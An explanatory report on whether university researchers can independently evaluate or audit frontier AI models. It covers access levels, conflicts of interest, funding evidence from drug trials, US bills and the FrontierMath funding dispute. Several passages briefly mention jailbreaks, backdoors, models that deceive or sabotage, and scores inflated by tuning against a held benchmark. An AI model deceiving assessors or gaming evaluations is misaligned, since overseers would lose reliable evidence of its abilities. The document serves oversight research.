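# University researchers as independent assessors of frontier AI

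## What it means for academics to assess AI systems

In academic assessment of AI, university researchers test AI systems and report what the systems can do and whether the companies behind them have described them accurately. For a long time this was ordinary laboratory work. Most academics in the field studied models whose data, methods and parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training) were open to anyone, according to Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The strongest systems are now commercial products. Industry accounts for over 90% of notable AI models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, and companies increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. Academics who want to test one of these systems usually have to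 do so on its owner's terms.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest model behind ChatGPT. The developer is the company that builds and releases the model, which in ChatGPT's case is OpenAI. A bank that puts the same model into its customer helpline is only a user.

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. An audit checks a developer's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard and ends in a judgement. For example, driving a car round a track to see how far it goes on a gallon of fuel is an evaluation. The US Environmental Protection Agency conducts an audit when it checks the mileage that a manufacturer has declared, an example used in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024).

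There is less agreement on where the frontier begins. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. California's 2025 law, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as computers improve, so state officials must review it every year, starting by January 2027. They must also aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Outsiders can run tests to see how a model ranks, but they can't estimate the computation behind it without knowing roughly how big the model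 is and how much data it was trained on. Those are among the figures that companies have stopped publishing.

"Audit" is a contested word too. Cen and Alur apply it to work by academics and journalists. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, observe that by convention such outside scrutiny does not count as an audit, however much it has exposed. Brundage and colleagues use a still stricter definition of a frontier AI audit, which requires "deep, secure access to non-public information", and they concluded that as of December 2025 nobody was yet doing one in the full sense. On the stricter uses, most of what academics do with frontier models is evaluation, which produces evidence that others may use to judge the company that built the model.

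### Who picked the assessor

An assessor can be a member of the developer's staff, a contractor the developer picked, or an outsider it did not pick.

A developer's own staff know the most about its systems because they have the training records and the unreleased versions, and can test at any hour. But they work for a firm that wants to ship the product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so a launch can go ahead. Raji and colleagues give the example of Google, which dismissed researchers on an internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that later proved central to its plans.

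A contractor brings an outside perspective, but the company writes the contract, which sets the scope of the work and often the terms of publication. Raji and colleagues note that when the consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue's hiring software, HireVue controlled the public's access to the audit, and conflicting reports of the findings followed.

An outside assessor whom the developer did not choose has no contract to lose. Before 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. For years it therefore overlooked that Asian and African American people could be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy and research group, did compare error rates between groups in its *Gender Shades* audit. Raji and colleagues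 use the case to show that a competent official tester can miss a large problem when no outsider is asking a different question. The outsider's weakness is access, since a company has little reason to grant it to an examiner it did not choose.

A university affiliation does not determine whether a researcher is a contractor or an outsider, because the same professor could test a model under a contract with its developer or through an ordinary paid account. The term "third-party" does not make this distinction clear, because it is used inconsistently. Cen and Alur define a "third-party" auditor as one that the company did not hire, but Raji and colleagues list among third-party audits a human rights study of Myanmar for which Facebook engaged a non-profit organisation in 2018. California's law requires the largest developers to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved"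 in assessing catastrophic risk, but its list of definitions does not include the term. A reader who sees it in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, still has to find out who chose the tester and who paid.

### What a tester can and cannot see

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as any chatbot customer does. That is enough to prove that a fault exists. If a model gives working instructions for making a poison, the transcript proves it, and nobody needs to know how the model works inside. For Cen and Alur, the great merit of black-box evidence is that it leaves no doubt that the system produced the output. The tester can also run the same test cheaply on models that are built very differently, without needing access to trade secrets.

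It is much harder to prove that a model lacks a behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 tries. A tester who sends that prompt 1,000 times has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of never seeing the answer, and this assumes the tester has already found the right prompt. There are far too many possible prompts to search, so testers rely on judgement about which ones matter. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on a particular behaviour).

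A black-box tester also has trouble explaining results. When a chatbot declines to answer a question about pathogens, the model may lack the information, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have stopped the exchange. When a chatbot scores well on an exam, the questions may have been in its training data.

Deeper access means anything beyond this, and different kinds of it answer different questions:

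- A version with fewer safeguards shows whether a refusal was hiding real ability.
- The probabilities that a model assigns to each successive word fragment let a tester multiply them together and work out how likely a given answer is, without waiting for it to turn up by luck.
- With the weights (the parameters themselves) and the activations (the values that pass through the model as it runs), a tester can search systematically for inputs that cause failures. Fine-tuning, which is a short bout of further training, can bring out harmful abilities that lay dormant.
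- Internal documents can show whether exam questions leaked into the training data, and what the company's own testers found.

Even a researcher with all of a model's weights cannot tell from them how the company chose its data or whether it ignored a warning. Casper and colleagues point out that this requires access to the company's documents. The boundaries between categories of access are also a matter of judgment. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class access to model versions without safeguards and to the raw text of a model's reasoning as black-box, because the tester still only enters prompts and reads outputs. Ordinary customers generally get neither, so it seems more useful to count both as deeper access that outsiders have to request.

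Cen and Alur hold that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit and that full access to the whole training process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. The two positions can be reconciled using Cen and Alur's own framework, which treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test whose starting hypothesis works like a legal presumption. If a model is presumed acceptable, the critic has the burden of proof, and one damning transcript may meet it. If the model is presumed dangerous, the developer has the burden, and harmless transcripts are unlikely to be enough, however many there are. Academics with ordinary accounts are therefore much better equipped to show that a model is unacceptable than to show that it is safe.

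Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as the public. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it concretely. Developers have reasons for caution. Charnock and colleagues explain that a tester who sees a model's output probabilities may be able to reconstruct details of its architecture, and that a version without safeguards would be useful to a criminal. They think companies can manage most of these risks with measures already common in other industries, such as supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire.

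### What universities bring and what they lack

Academic freedom is the best-known argument for giving this work to universities. The American Association of University Professors' *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* says academics are entitled to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", and defends tenure as the job security they need to use that freedom. But tenure protects professors chiefly from their own employers. It does not override a confidentiality agreement that a professor has signed with an AI company, and the doctoral students who often run the experiments do not have it.

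Academics are free to publish and also close to obliged to, because their careers depend on published work, whereas a consultant can be paid for a report that only the client reads. The same incentive favours striking results, and a finding that a model behaves as advertised may be harder to publish in a journal. Universities also don't sell competing chatbots. They employ people from many disciplines, which matters more as the range of concerns grows. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover risks from biological weapons and stolen model weights to emotional dependence on chatbots, and a large university may have a microbiologist, a security researcher and a psychiatrist on the same campus.

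Computing power is the most obvious thing academics lack. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the chips that run AI models, at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing. How much this limits them depends on the test. Questioning a commercial model takes money but no GPUs, because the model runs on the developer's machines. Examining the internals of a frontier-size model takes far more than four GPUs, and academics can't build a comparable model to check a company's account of its methods. The research group Epoch AI identified no notable model from academia in 2024. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes formal academic freedom alongside "a material inability to investigate" these systems. In the United States, the pilot of NAIRR,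 a shared national resource for AI research, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Public machines of this kind help academics study models that anyone can download, but don't give them access to closed ones.

Secure facilities are another gap. A developer that shares sensitive material may expect screened staff, logged access and a locked room, but an ordinary university department, with its open doors and visiting students, has little of this.

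Speed is also a problem for academic assessors. Developers have sometimes given outside testers a week or less with a new model, while a grant application or a journal's review can take months. Brundage and colleagues warn that because companies keep changing their systems, a conclusion that was right at the time of the test can mislead within days or weeks.

Academics also have little legal support. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports on a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Terms of service often forbid the kind of probing that safety research requires, and a researcher who goes ahead risks a suspended account or a lawsuit. A doctoral student in a dispute with a company's legal department has only the help the university is willing to give.

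### Six routes to a frontier system

The route by which an academic reaches a frontier system largely decides who controls the terms:

- Public access: the researcher opens an account like any other customer and gets black-box access, which the company can withdraw.
- Company partnership: the researcher and the developer agree on a project, and the developer supplies data, models or staff time for it.
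- Legal right: a law obliges the company to share data with researchers whom it did not pick, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for services including ChatGPT, which regulators brought under its strictest rules in August 2026, as reported by Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*.
- Pre-release testing: the developer invites outsiders to examine a model before the public can use it, usually under a confidentiality agreement.
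- Government institute: the researcher works for or with a public body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, that makes its own arrangements with developers.
- Advisory panel: a government or international body appoints academics to weigh evidence that others have mostly gathered, and to tell officials what it means.

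## Judging whether an assessor is independent

A university affiliation on a paper shows who employs the researchers. To judge how independent they were, it also helps to know who chose the question, who paid, who granted access and could withdraw it, who could stop or edit publication, and who could punish the researchers afterwards.

### One project, five questions

Suppose a computer scientist and a pharmacist at the same university want to know whether a popular chatbot gives worse advice on medicine doses in Spanish than in English. They write 2,000 questions and plan to ask each one ten times in each language, for a total of 40,000 exchanges. The chatbot's developer hears about the plan and offers to help.

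Suppose researchers plan to compare a chatbot's performance in different languages, and the company that makes it suggests comparing the chatbot with an ordinary web search instead. That study would be reasonable, and the chatbot would probably do well. Nobody would have to falsify anything, but the researchers would lose the language comparison that was the reason for the project. The hiring-software company Pymetrics had a similar say in its "cooperative audit" with computer scientists at Northeastern University. Raji and colleagues object that the arrangement let the company help frame the auditors' questions.

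The company also offers $150,000, which would support a doctoral student for about two years but leave a third year unfunded. It promises that the money does not depend on the results. Brundage and colleagues consider such a promise necessary but not enough, because an assessor may still expect future work to depend on a favourable finding.

The researchers could run the whole test through an ordinary paid account. The company offers free use and a higher daily question limit, which would cut the work from months to a week. But if it withdraws the offer after the English half is finished, the team will have nothing to compare those answers with.

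In return, the company wants to read the manuscript 60 days before it is published. This may be harmless. A company can spot real mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to let it correct factual errors and to keep its objections on record. If the researchers can publish despite a disagreement, the review only delays them by two months, but if they need the company's consent, it gives the company a veto.

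Now suppose the published paper reports that Spanish speakers get dangerous advice twice as often. The company could close the researchers' accounts, turn down their next proposal or have its lawyers write to the university. Researchers at New York University received a cease-and-desist order over their study of Facebook's advertising algorithm, one of several such cases that Raji and colleagues list. The student, who hopes to work in the industry, has more to fear than a tenured professor. These risks can affect how the team words its conclusions even if the company threatens no one.

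Few projects would look fully independent on all five questions. The team could reasonably accept the free access, declare it, and refuse the veto. A veto does the most damage because readers never learn about the papers a company blocks, whereas they can discount a paper that declares its funding.

### Four kinds of assessor

Universities, specialist non-profits, commercial auditors and government institutes all assess frontier AI. Among the specialists, METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks AI systems can finish on their own, and Apollo Research for testing whether models deceive people. The comparison below is based largely on Brundage and colleagues' account of the field at the end of 2025.

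| Assessor | Independence | Skill | Speed | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Salaries come from elsewhere, but grants and data may come from developers | Deep in single subjects, thin on how companies work | Slow, because grants and journals take months | Mostly the public version |
| METR, Apollo Research | No rival product to sell, but a need for developers' goodwill | Strong on dangerous abilities and deception | Days to weeks | Sometimes unreleased versions and internal reports |
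| Commercial auditor | Fees usually come from the company under audit | Strong on records, procedures and security, with few AI specialists | Weeks to months | Whatever the contract allows |
| Government institute | No commercial stake, but exposed to politics | Strong on security, with trouble hiring enough experts | Fast enough to test before release | Deeper than most, though developers can refuse |

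The UK and US institutes used early access to models to find safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. A professor with an ordinary account could not have tested those models until they were public. METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first frontier audits to reach even the lowest grade.

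Public authority does not guarantee access to models. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). An institute that relies on companies to invite it has some of the same reasons as a professor to stay on good terms with them.

### The case for outsiders

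Raji and colleagues wrote *Outsider Oversight* in 2022 because most proposed laws on algorithms relied on audits that companies would commission, pay for and control. They argue that such audits tend to focus on the concerns of customers and regulators. For example, a firm that sells software to police departments is likely to ask whether officers find it useful, but the people those officers stop may have other concerns. Outsiders have investigated such concerns, and their findings have led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and redesigned products.

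The paper surveys 13 audit schemes in other fields, from organic food to nursing homes, to work out what outsiders need. Every scheme gives auditors some information that the public can't get. In every scheme where a company picks and pays its own third-party auditor, the auditor must be accredited. AI had neither arrangement. The paper warns that if a developer picks the auditor, pays the fee, sets the scope and can ignore the result, the audit may be no different in practice from the developer checking itself.

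Much of the evidence from those fields concerns how auditors' judgement becomes biased. In a two-year trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firm they inspected. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Patients at 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards around the time of inspections, which suggests that staff tidied up for the visit. An AI company that knows which week a tester is coming could make similar temporary improvements.

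The paper therefore proposes having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. An oversight board would discipline auditors, and a register would hold at least a summary of every audit result. The paper also proposes extending access beyond academics to journalists, law firms and public interest groups. It argues that academics look for questions new enough to publish, which may not be the ones affected communities need answered.

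None of this evidence shows that an untrained outsider does the job well. In one study, food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a trial, training and peer review made inspectors more consistent. Raji and colleagues accept this and support training and accreditation. They also concede that their evidence is selective and that its lessons may work only in combination, since deep access may be of little use to an auditor who isn't independent.

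### The case for professional auditors

The 2026 auditing proposal's lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that could expect to carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions.

The paper's central argument is that a test of one product can be accurate and still mislead people about the company. A developer has many models at once, so an outsider may show that the public chatbot is well behaved while a version with fewer restrictions runs inside the company. The model weights may also be on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy them and use them without the safeguards. Finding this out requires interviewing staff and reading internal records, so the paper calls for professional auditors to examine the whole company against agreed standards.

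Under the proposal, private firms and non-profits would do most of the auditing, while governments would set minimum standards and act against negligent auditors. The stated reasons are that governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with new models, and that spreading the work keeps any one institution from holding all the power over AI.

How much an audit can promise depends on its depth, which the proposal divides into four AI Assurance Levels:

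| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months with one system, including versions with filters off and some internal documents | No glaring problems, if the company's own statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with some access to model internals, decision records and staff | The company ran its tests as it described, and followed its rules in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
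| 3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment would come to light | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous work by several teams, with surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Even a determined and well-funded deception would come to light | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call these cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

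These prices are high for a university laboratory. Even the cheapest level 1 audit would cost twice the grant in the chatbot example. The proposal does allow academics to contribute as specialists, so a lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole report and bring in a microbiologist to assess the risk of biological weapons.

Professional auditors have failed too. The energy company Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion while Arthur Andersen audited its accounts, which Raji and colleagues partly attribute to Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client. To prevent similar failures, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and make staff wait before moving between auditor and developer. Other professions treat it as a warning sign when one client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI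 auditors could stay below that, because there are so few frontier developers. From level 3 upwards, they would require someone other than the developer to pay.

Both papers call for an oversight board like the one Congress created for financial auditors after Enron, and both caution against letting a company choose its own auditor. They differ more over whose work should count. An advocacy group with a laptop can show that a product fails people its maker overlooked, but it can't rule out that the company has a hidden model. A professional auditor might find that model but not think to check how the product works for those people.

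### Are academics independent by default?

Academics start with some independence because universities pay their salaries and they are free to publish. But Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts own shares in frontier companies, and a university post does not rule this out. A professor may also consult for a developer or hope to place students there.

The claim that university researchers are independent holds best for a team with a public grant, an ordinary account and no agreement with the developer. Such a team also has the least access, since deeper access usually comes with a contract on the developer's terms. It is therefore a mistake to extend the trust academics earn from working without an agreement to a confidential project inside a company.

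Defenders of academic assessment can reply that no single assessor has to be free of every pressure if several assessors who answer to different people check the same system. The *Gender Shades* audit corrected a government laboratory in this way. Brundage and colleagues also want a large and varied pool of auditors and, for their highest assurance level, several teams with no shared dependencies.

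Having several assessors is a good safeguard only if the developer can't choose which one the public hears from. When ten universities compete for one developer's data, the developer can pick the friendliest and turn the others away. The assessors' work also has to overlap. If one group tests medical advice and another tests cyberattacks, neither will catch the other's mistakes.

### Who may assess under US law

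American lawmakers have so far paid more attention to whether developers use outside assessors than to who may be one. California's SB 53 requires disclosure about third-party evaluators, but neither it nor New York's RAISE Act licenses them. A developer can choose a university, a non-profit or a consultancy. Brundage and colleagues' comparison shows that the two laws fully cover information security risks such as the theft of model weights, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

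Other states have gone further. Illinois passed a law in May 2026 requiring annual third-party audits. A Massachusetts proposal would have outside evaluators test the models themselves every four months. Anthropic supports the proposal, while Google and OpenAI oppose it, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. As of early September, a conference committee had not decided whether to keep the proposal's text.

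The main proposal in the U.S. Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It would create two kinds of assessor. One is an auditor, who would check every year whether a frontier developer follows its own safety framework. The audit would be mandatory for developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would need relevant experience but no licence, and neither side could hold a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay the auditor, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

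Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough. A new official in the Commerce Department would license these organisations. Applicants would have to report their funding and show that they are independent of the whole AI industry, which is harder than showing independence from one client. The bill does not exclude universities, but a university with research gifts from several AI companies might struggle to qualify. A professor could instead work as a subcontractor, under the same conflict-of-interest rules. The organisation would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften them first.

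Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft, which Politico published in October. Under it, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). But the evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). The company has since promised to rewrite the passage on overriding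 state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

Bullock's prediction fits evidence that Raji and colleagues collected on vehicle inspections, where car owners who can choose an inspector favour lenient ones. It is less clear that licensing would solve the problem. Several studies in the same review found that stricter licensing of accountants and dentists did not improve their work. Licensing also tends to reduce the supply of practitioners, so Raji and colleagues leaned towards accreditation by a professional body. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still choose and pay its verification organisation. The bill's stronger protection is the threat of losing the licence. The official would have to revoke it if models the organisation had verified proved inadequately protected against catastrophe, unless the organisation had identified the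 fault and recommended an adequate remedy.

Neither federal text had become law by late October. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the FRONTIER Act passes, it will stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk auditing rules on AI developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets.

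## Paying for the work without losing independence

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still pay the organisations that assess them. The best evidence on the effects of such payments comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for many trials of their own products. Most trial reports name their funders, so researchers can compare results by funder. They have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

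### Evidence from drug trials

The main summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation known for systematic reviews of medical evidence. The team found 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers compared more than 8,000 trials. The team pooled the results as risk ratios. A risk ratio here is the share of company-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

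| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence for that figure as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to use.

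The reviewers found no sign that sponsored trials are badly run, which would have been the obvious explanation. Sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients to groups, following them up and reporting all the outcomes. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks of study quality miss an industry bias.

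Such a bias can arise without fraud. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) lists the reviewers' possible explanations, including how the question is framed, how the study is designed and analyzed, and "spin" in the conclusions. A company might test its drug against a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the drug they already prescribe. The trial could then favor the sponsor even if every measurement were correct. Spin would also explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies match their results less often than those of other studies.

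Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since a company has good reason to spend its money on products that already look promising. A more recent analysis, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 409 industry-sponsored trials and found results in the sponsor's favour in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. This difference is also ambiguous, because a second funder may have made the researchers more careful, or public bodies may prefer to join trials whose outcome is less certain.

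### What carries over to AI

The same kinds of bias can easily arise in AI assessment. A developer that pays for a test can suggest tasks its model does well on, and a research team can describe the same 10% failure rate as "low" or "worrying". Peer reviewers won't catch either problem by checking the statistics.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI research. The Cochrane figures come from product trials with fairly uniform designs, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about how industry money affects basic science. An evaluation of a commercial chatbot resembles a drug trial, but much academic work on AI, such as inventing a better way to measure deception, is closer to basic science.

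AI research also has a safeguard that medicine lacks. Anyone with an account and the original prompts can repeat a black-box test in days, whereas repeating a drug trial can take years. The safeguard works only if the prompts are public and the developer still offers the same model.

A Cochrane-style comparison of AI evaluations, sorted by who paid for them, would be useful. The main obstacle is that AI researchers often don't disclose their funding.

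### How much industry money there is

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) checked whether 267 research professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had received grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that 52% had received such funding at some point in their careers.

That percentage leaves out 118 professors who had published too little about their funding to classify. The true share could be anywhere from 29%, if none of them had taken company money, to 73%, if all of them had. For the 49 professors who had written about AI ethics, the reported share is 58% and the possible range is 39% to 71%.

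Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs at the companies and funding during graduate school. On this broader measure, 84% of the professors they could classify had a tie, as did 32 of the 33 who had written about ethics. These figures are probably too high, because professors with ties were easier to classify. One internship listed on a web page was enough to establish a tie, but ruling out ties required a reasonably full CV.

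The study doesn't examine whether the money changed anyone's findings, and Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that companies meant to influence research. They argue that professors who need grants will drift towards questions that companies like. When they showed drafts to colleagues, some objected that peer review would catch any bias. Abdalla and Abdalla replied that medicine has peer review too, and their reply seems right given what the Cochrane team found. Their running comparison with the tobacco industry is more open to objection. They concede that people largely see technology companies as a net benefit to society, and that the harm from an algorithm is much harder to demonstrate than the harm from cigarettes. They kept the comparison because it made readers take conflicts of interest more seriously.

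In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and their colleagues at Göttingen searched the acknowledgements of nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, while public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The industry share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data.

Ten per cent is far below the Abdallas' 52%, but the Abdallas counted any professor who had received even one award in their career, while the 10% includes only papers that acknowledge company money. Industry's share is also higher when measured by co-authorship instead of funding. In 2020, 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had an industry co-author. Gnewuch and Ruas classed 12% of industry-funded papers as highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none.

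Companies control more of the field's talent and computing power than their share of grants suggests. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, according to Allen and Taufer. Even a doctoral student on a public grant may therefore depend on industry for a future job and for any chance to work on the largest systems.

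### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the non-profit Epoch AI uses to test AI models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it. Epoch is not a university, but people trusted it for the same reasons they trust academics, because it sold no competing model and published its results. A university laboratory could have signed the same contract as Epoch and run into the same trouble.

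Epoch AI approached several funders for its FrontierMath benchmark before agreeing terms with OpenAI. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch then updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers.

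Many of the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath did not know that an AI company was funding it. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided ordinary online tools so that the problems wouldn't leak. One complaint, in the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, was that contributors should have been able to decide whether to help a developer in this way.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding source, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness. Epoch later said the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if Epoch could mention "an AI company" but not name OpenAI. In that case, Epoch could have warned every contributor without breaking the contract.

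Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, because outsiders could hardly check whether it was kept. Other commenters pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by running each experimental version of a model on the problems and keeping the changes that raise the score. After enough rounds, the score may overstate how well the model would do on unfamiliar problems.

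None of this shows that OpenAI's result was false. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch was still preparing that set, and settled on 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. It also promised to tell contributors and the public about industry funding and data access from the outset.

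Epoch was still free to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. But it couldn't share OpenAI's problems with anyone else without written permission, so OpenAI could practise on material its rivals never saw.

Epoch AI's current page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems. It has published only 12 of the 338 that remain, which protects the test from leaks but gives outsiders little chance of spotting mistakes. Epoch still works for OpenAI, and its *Funders* page lists two OpenAI projects for 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data.

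### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and researchers often neglect it. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half of the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry through past funding, collaboration or employment, and most of those papers didn't mention them. Reviewers and journal editors also had undisclosed ties, so the people checking the work could have the same conflict of interest as the people who wrote it.

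Even with a full declaration, readers can't tell how much to discount a result. A risk ratio of 1.27 summarizes thousands of trials and can't be used to identify which ones the money affected. Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to post complete funding information online, but they regard this as a first step. They would require anyone who claims to study how these companies' technologies affect society to be financially independent of the companies. They also admit that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies give access to their systems, so under this requirement some questions might go unanswered until the law forces companies to give access.

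### A cap on any one donor

A cap on how much of an assessor's income could come from one source would be hard for a specialist group like Epoch to meet. The donations with stated amounts on Epoch's funding page add up to about $50 million since 2022. About $48 million of that (96%) came from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, including a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026.

If Epoch had been required to keep every donor below 25%, Coefficient Giving could have given only about $700,000, because the other listed donors gave about $2.2 million in total. That would have left Epoch with less than $3 million. It could try to make up the difference with paid contracts, but its clients already include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. A strict cap could therefore make an assessor more dependent on the companies it assesses.

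A philanthropic donor at least has no model to sell, so a cap on developers' money is more useful than a cap on everyone's. The right level for the cap is hard to determine. The Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, gets about a third of its money from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla observe that the institute has said little about ethical problems its funders cause. They accept that the money may not be the reason, but suspect that the risk of losing a third of its budget has some effect.

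### Pooled funds and levies

In a pooled fund, several donors pay in and someone else chooses the projects. The environmental auditing trial in Raji and colleagues' review supports this arrangement. A blind fund also hides the donors' names from researchers, or the researchers' names from donors. There are so few frontier developers, though, that a research team could usually guess where the money came from.

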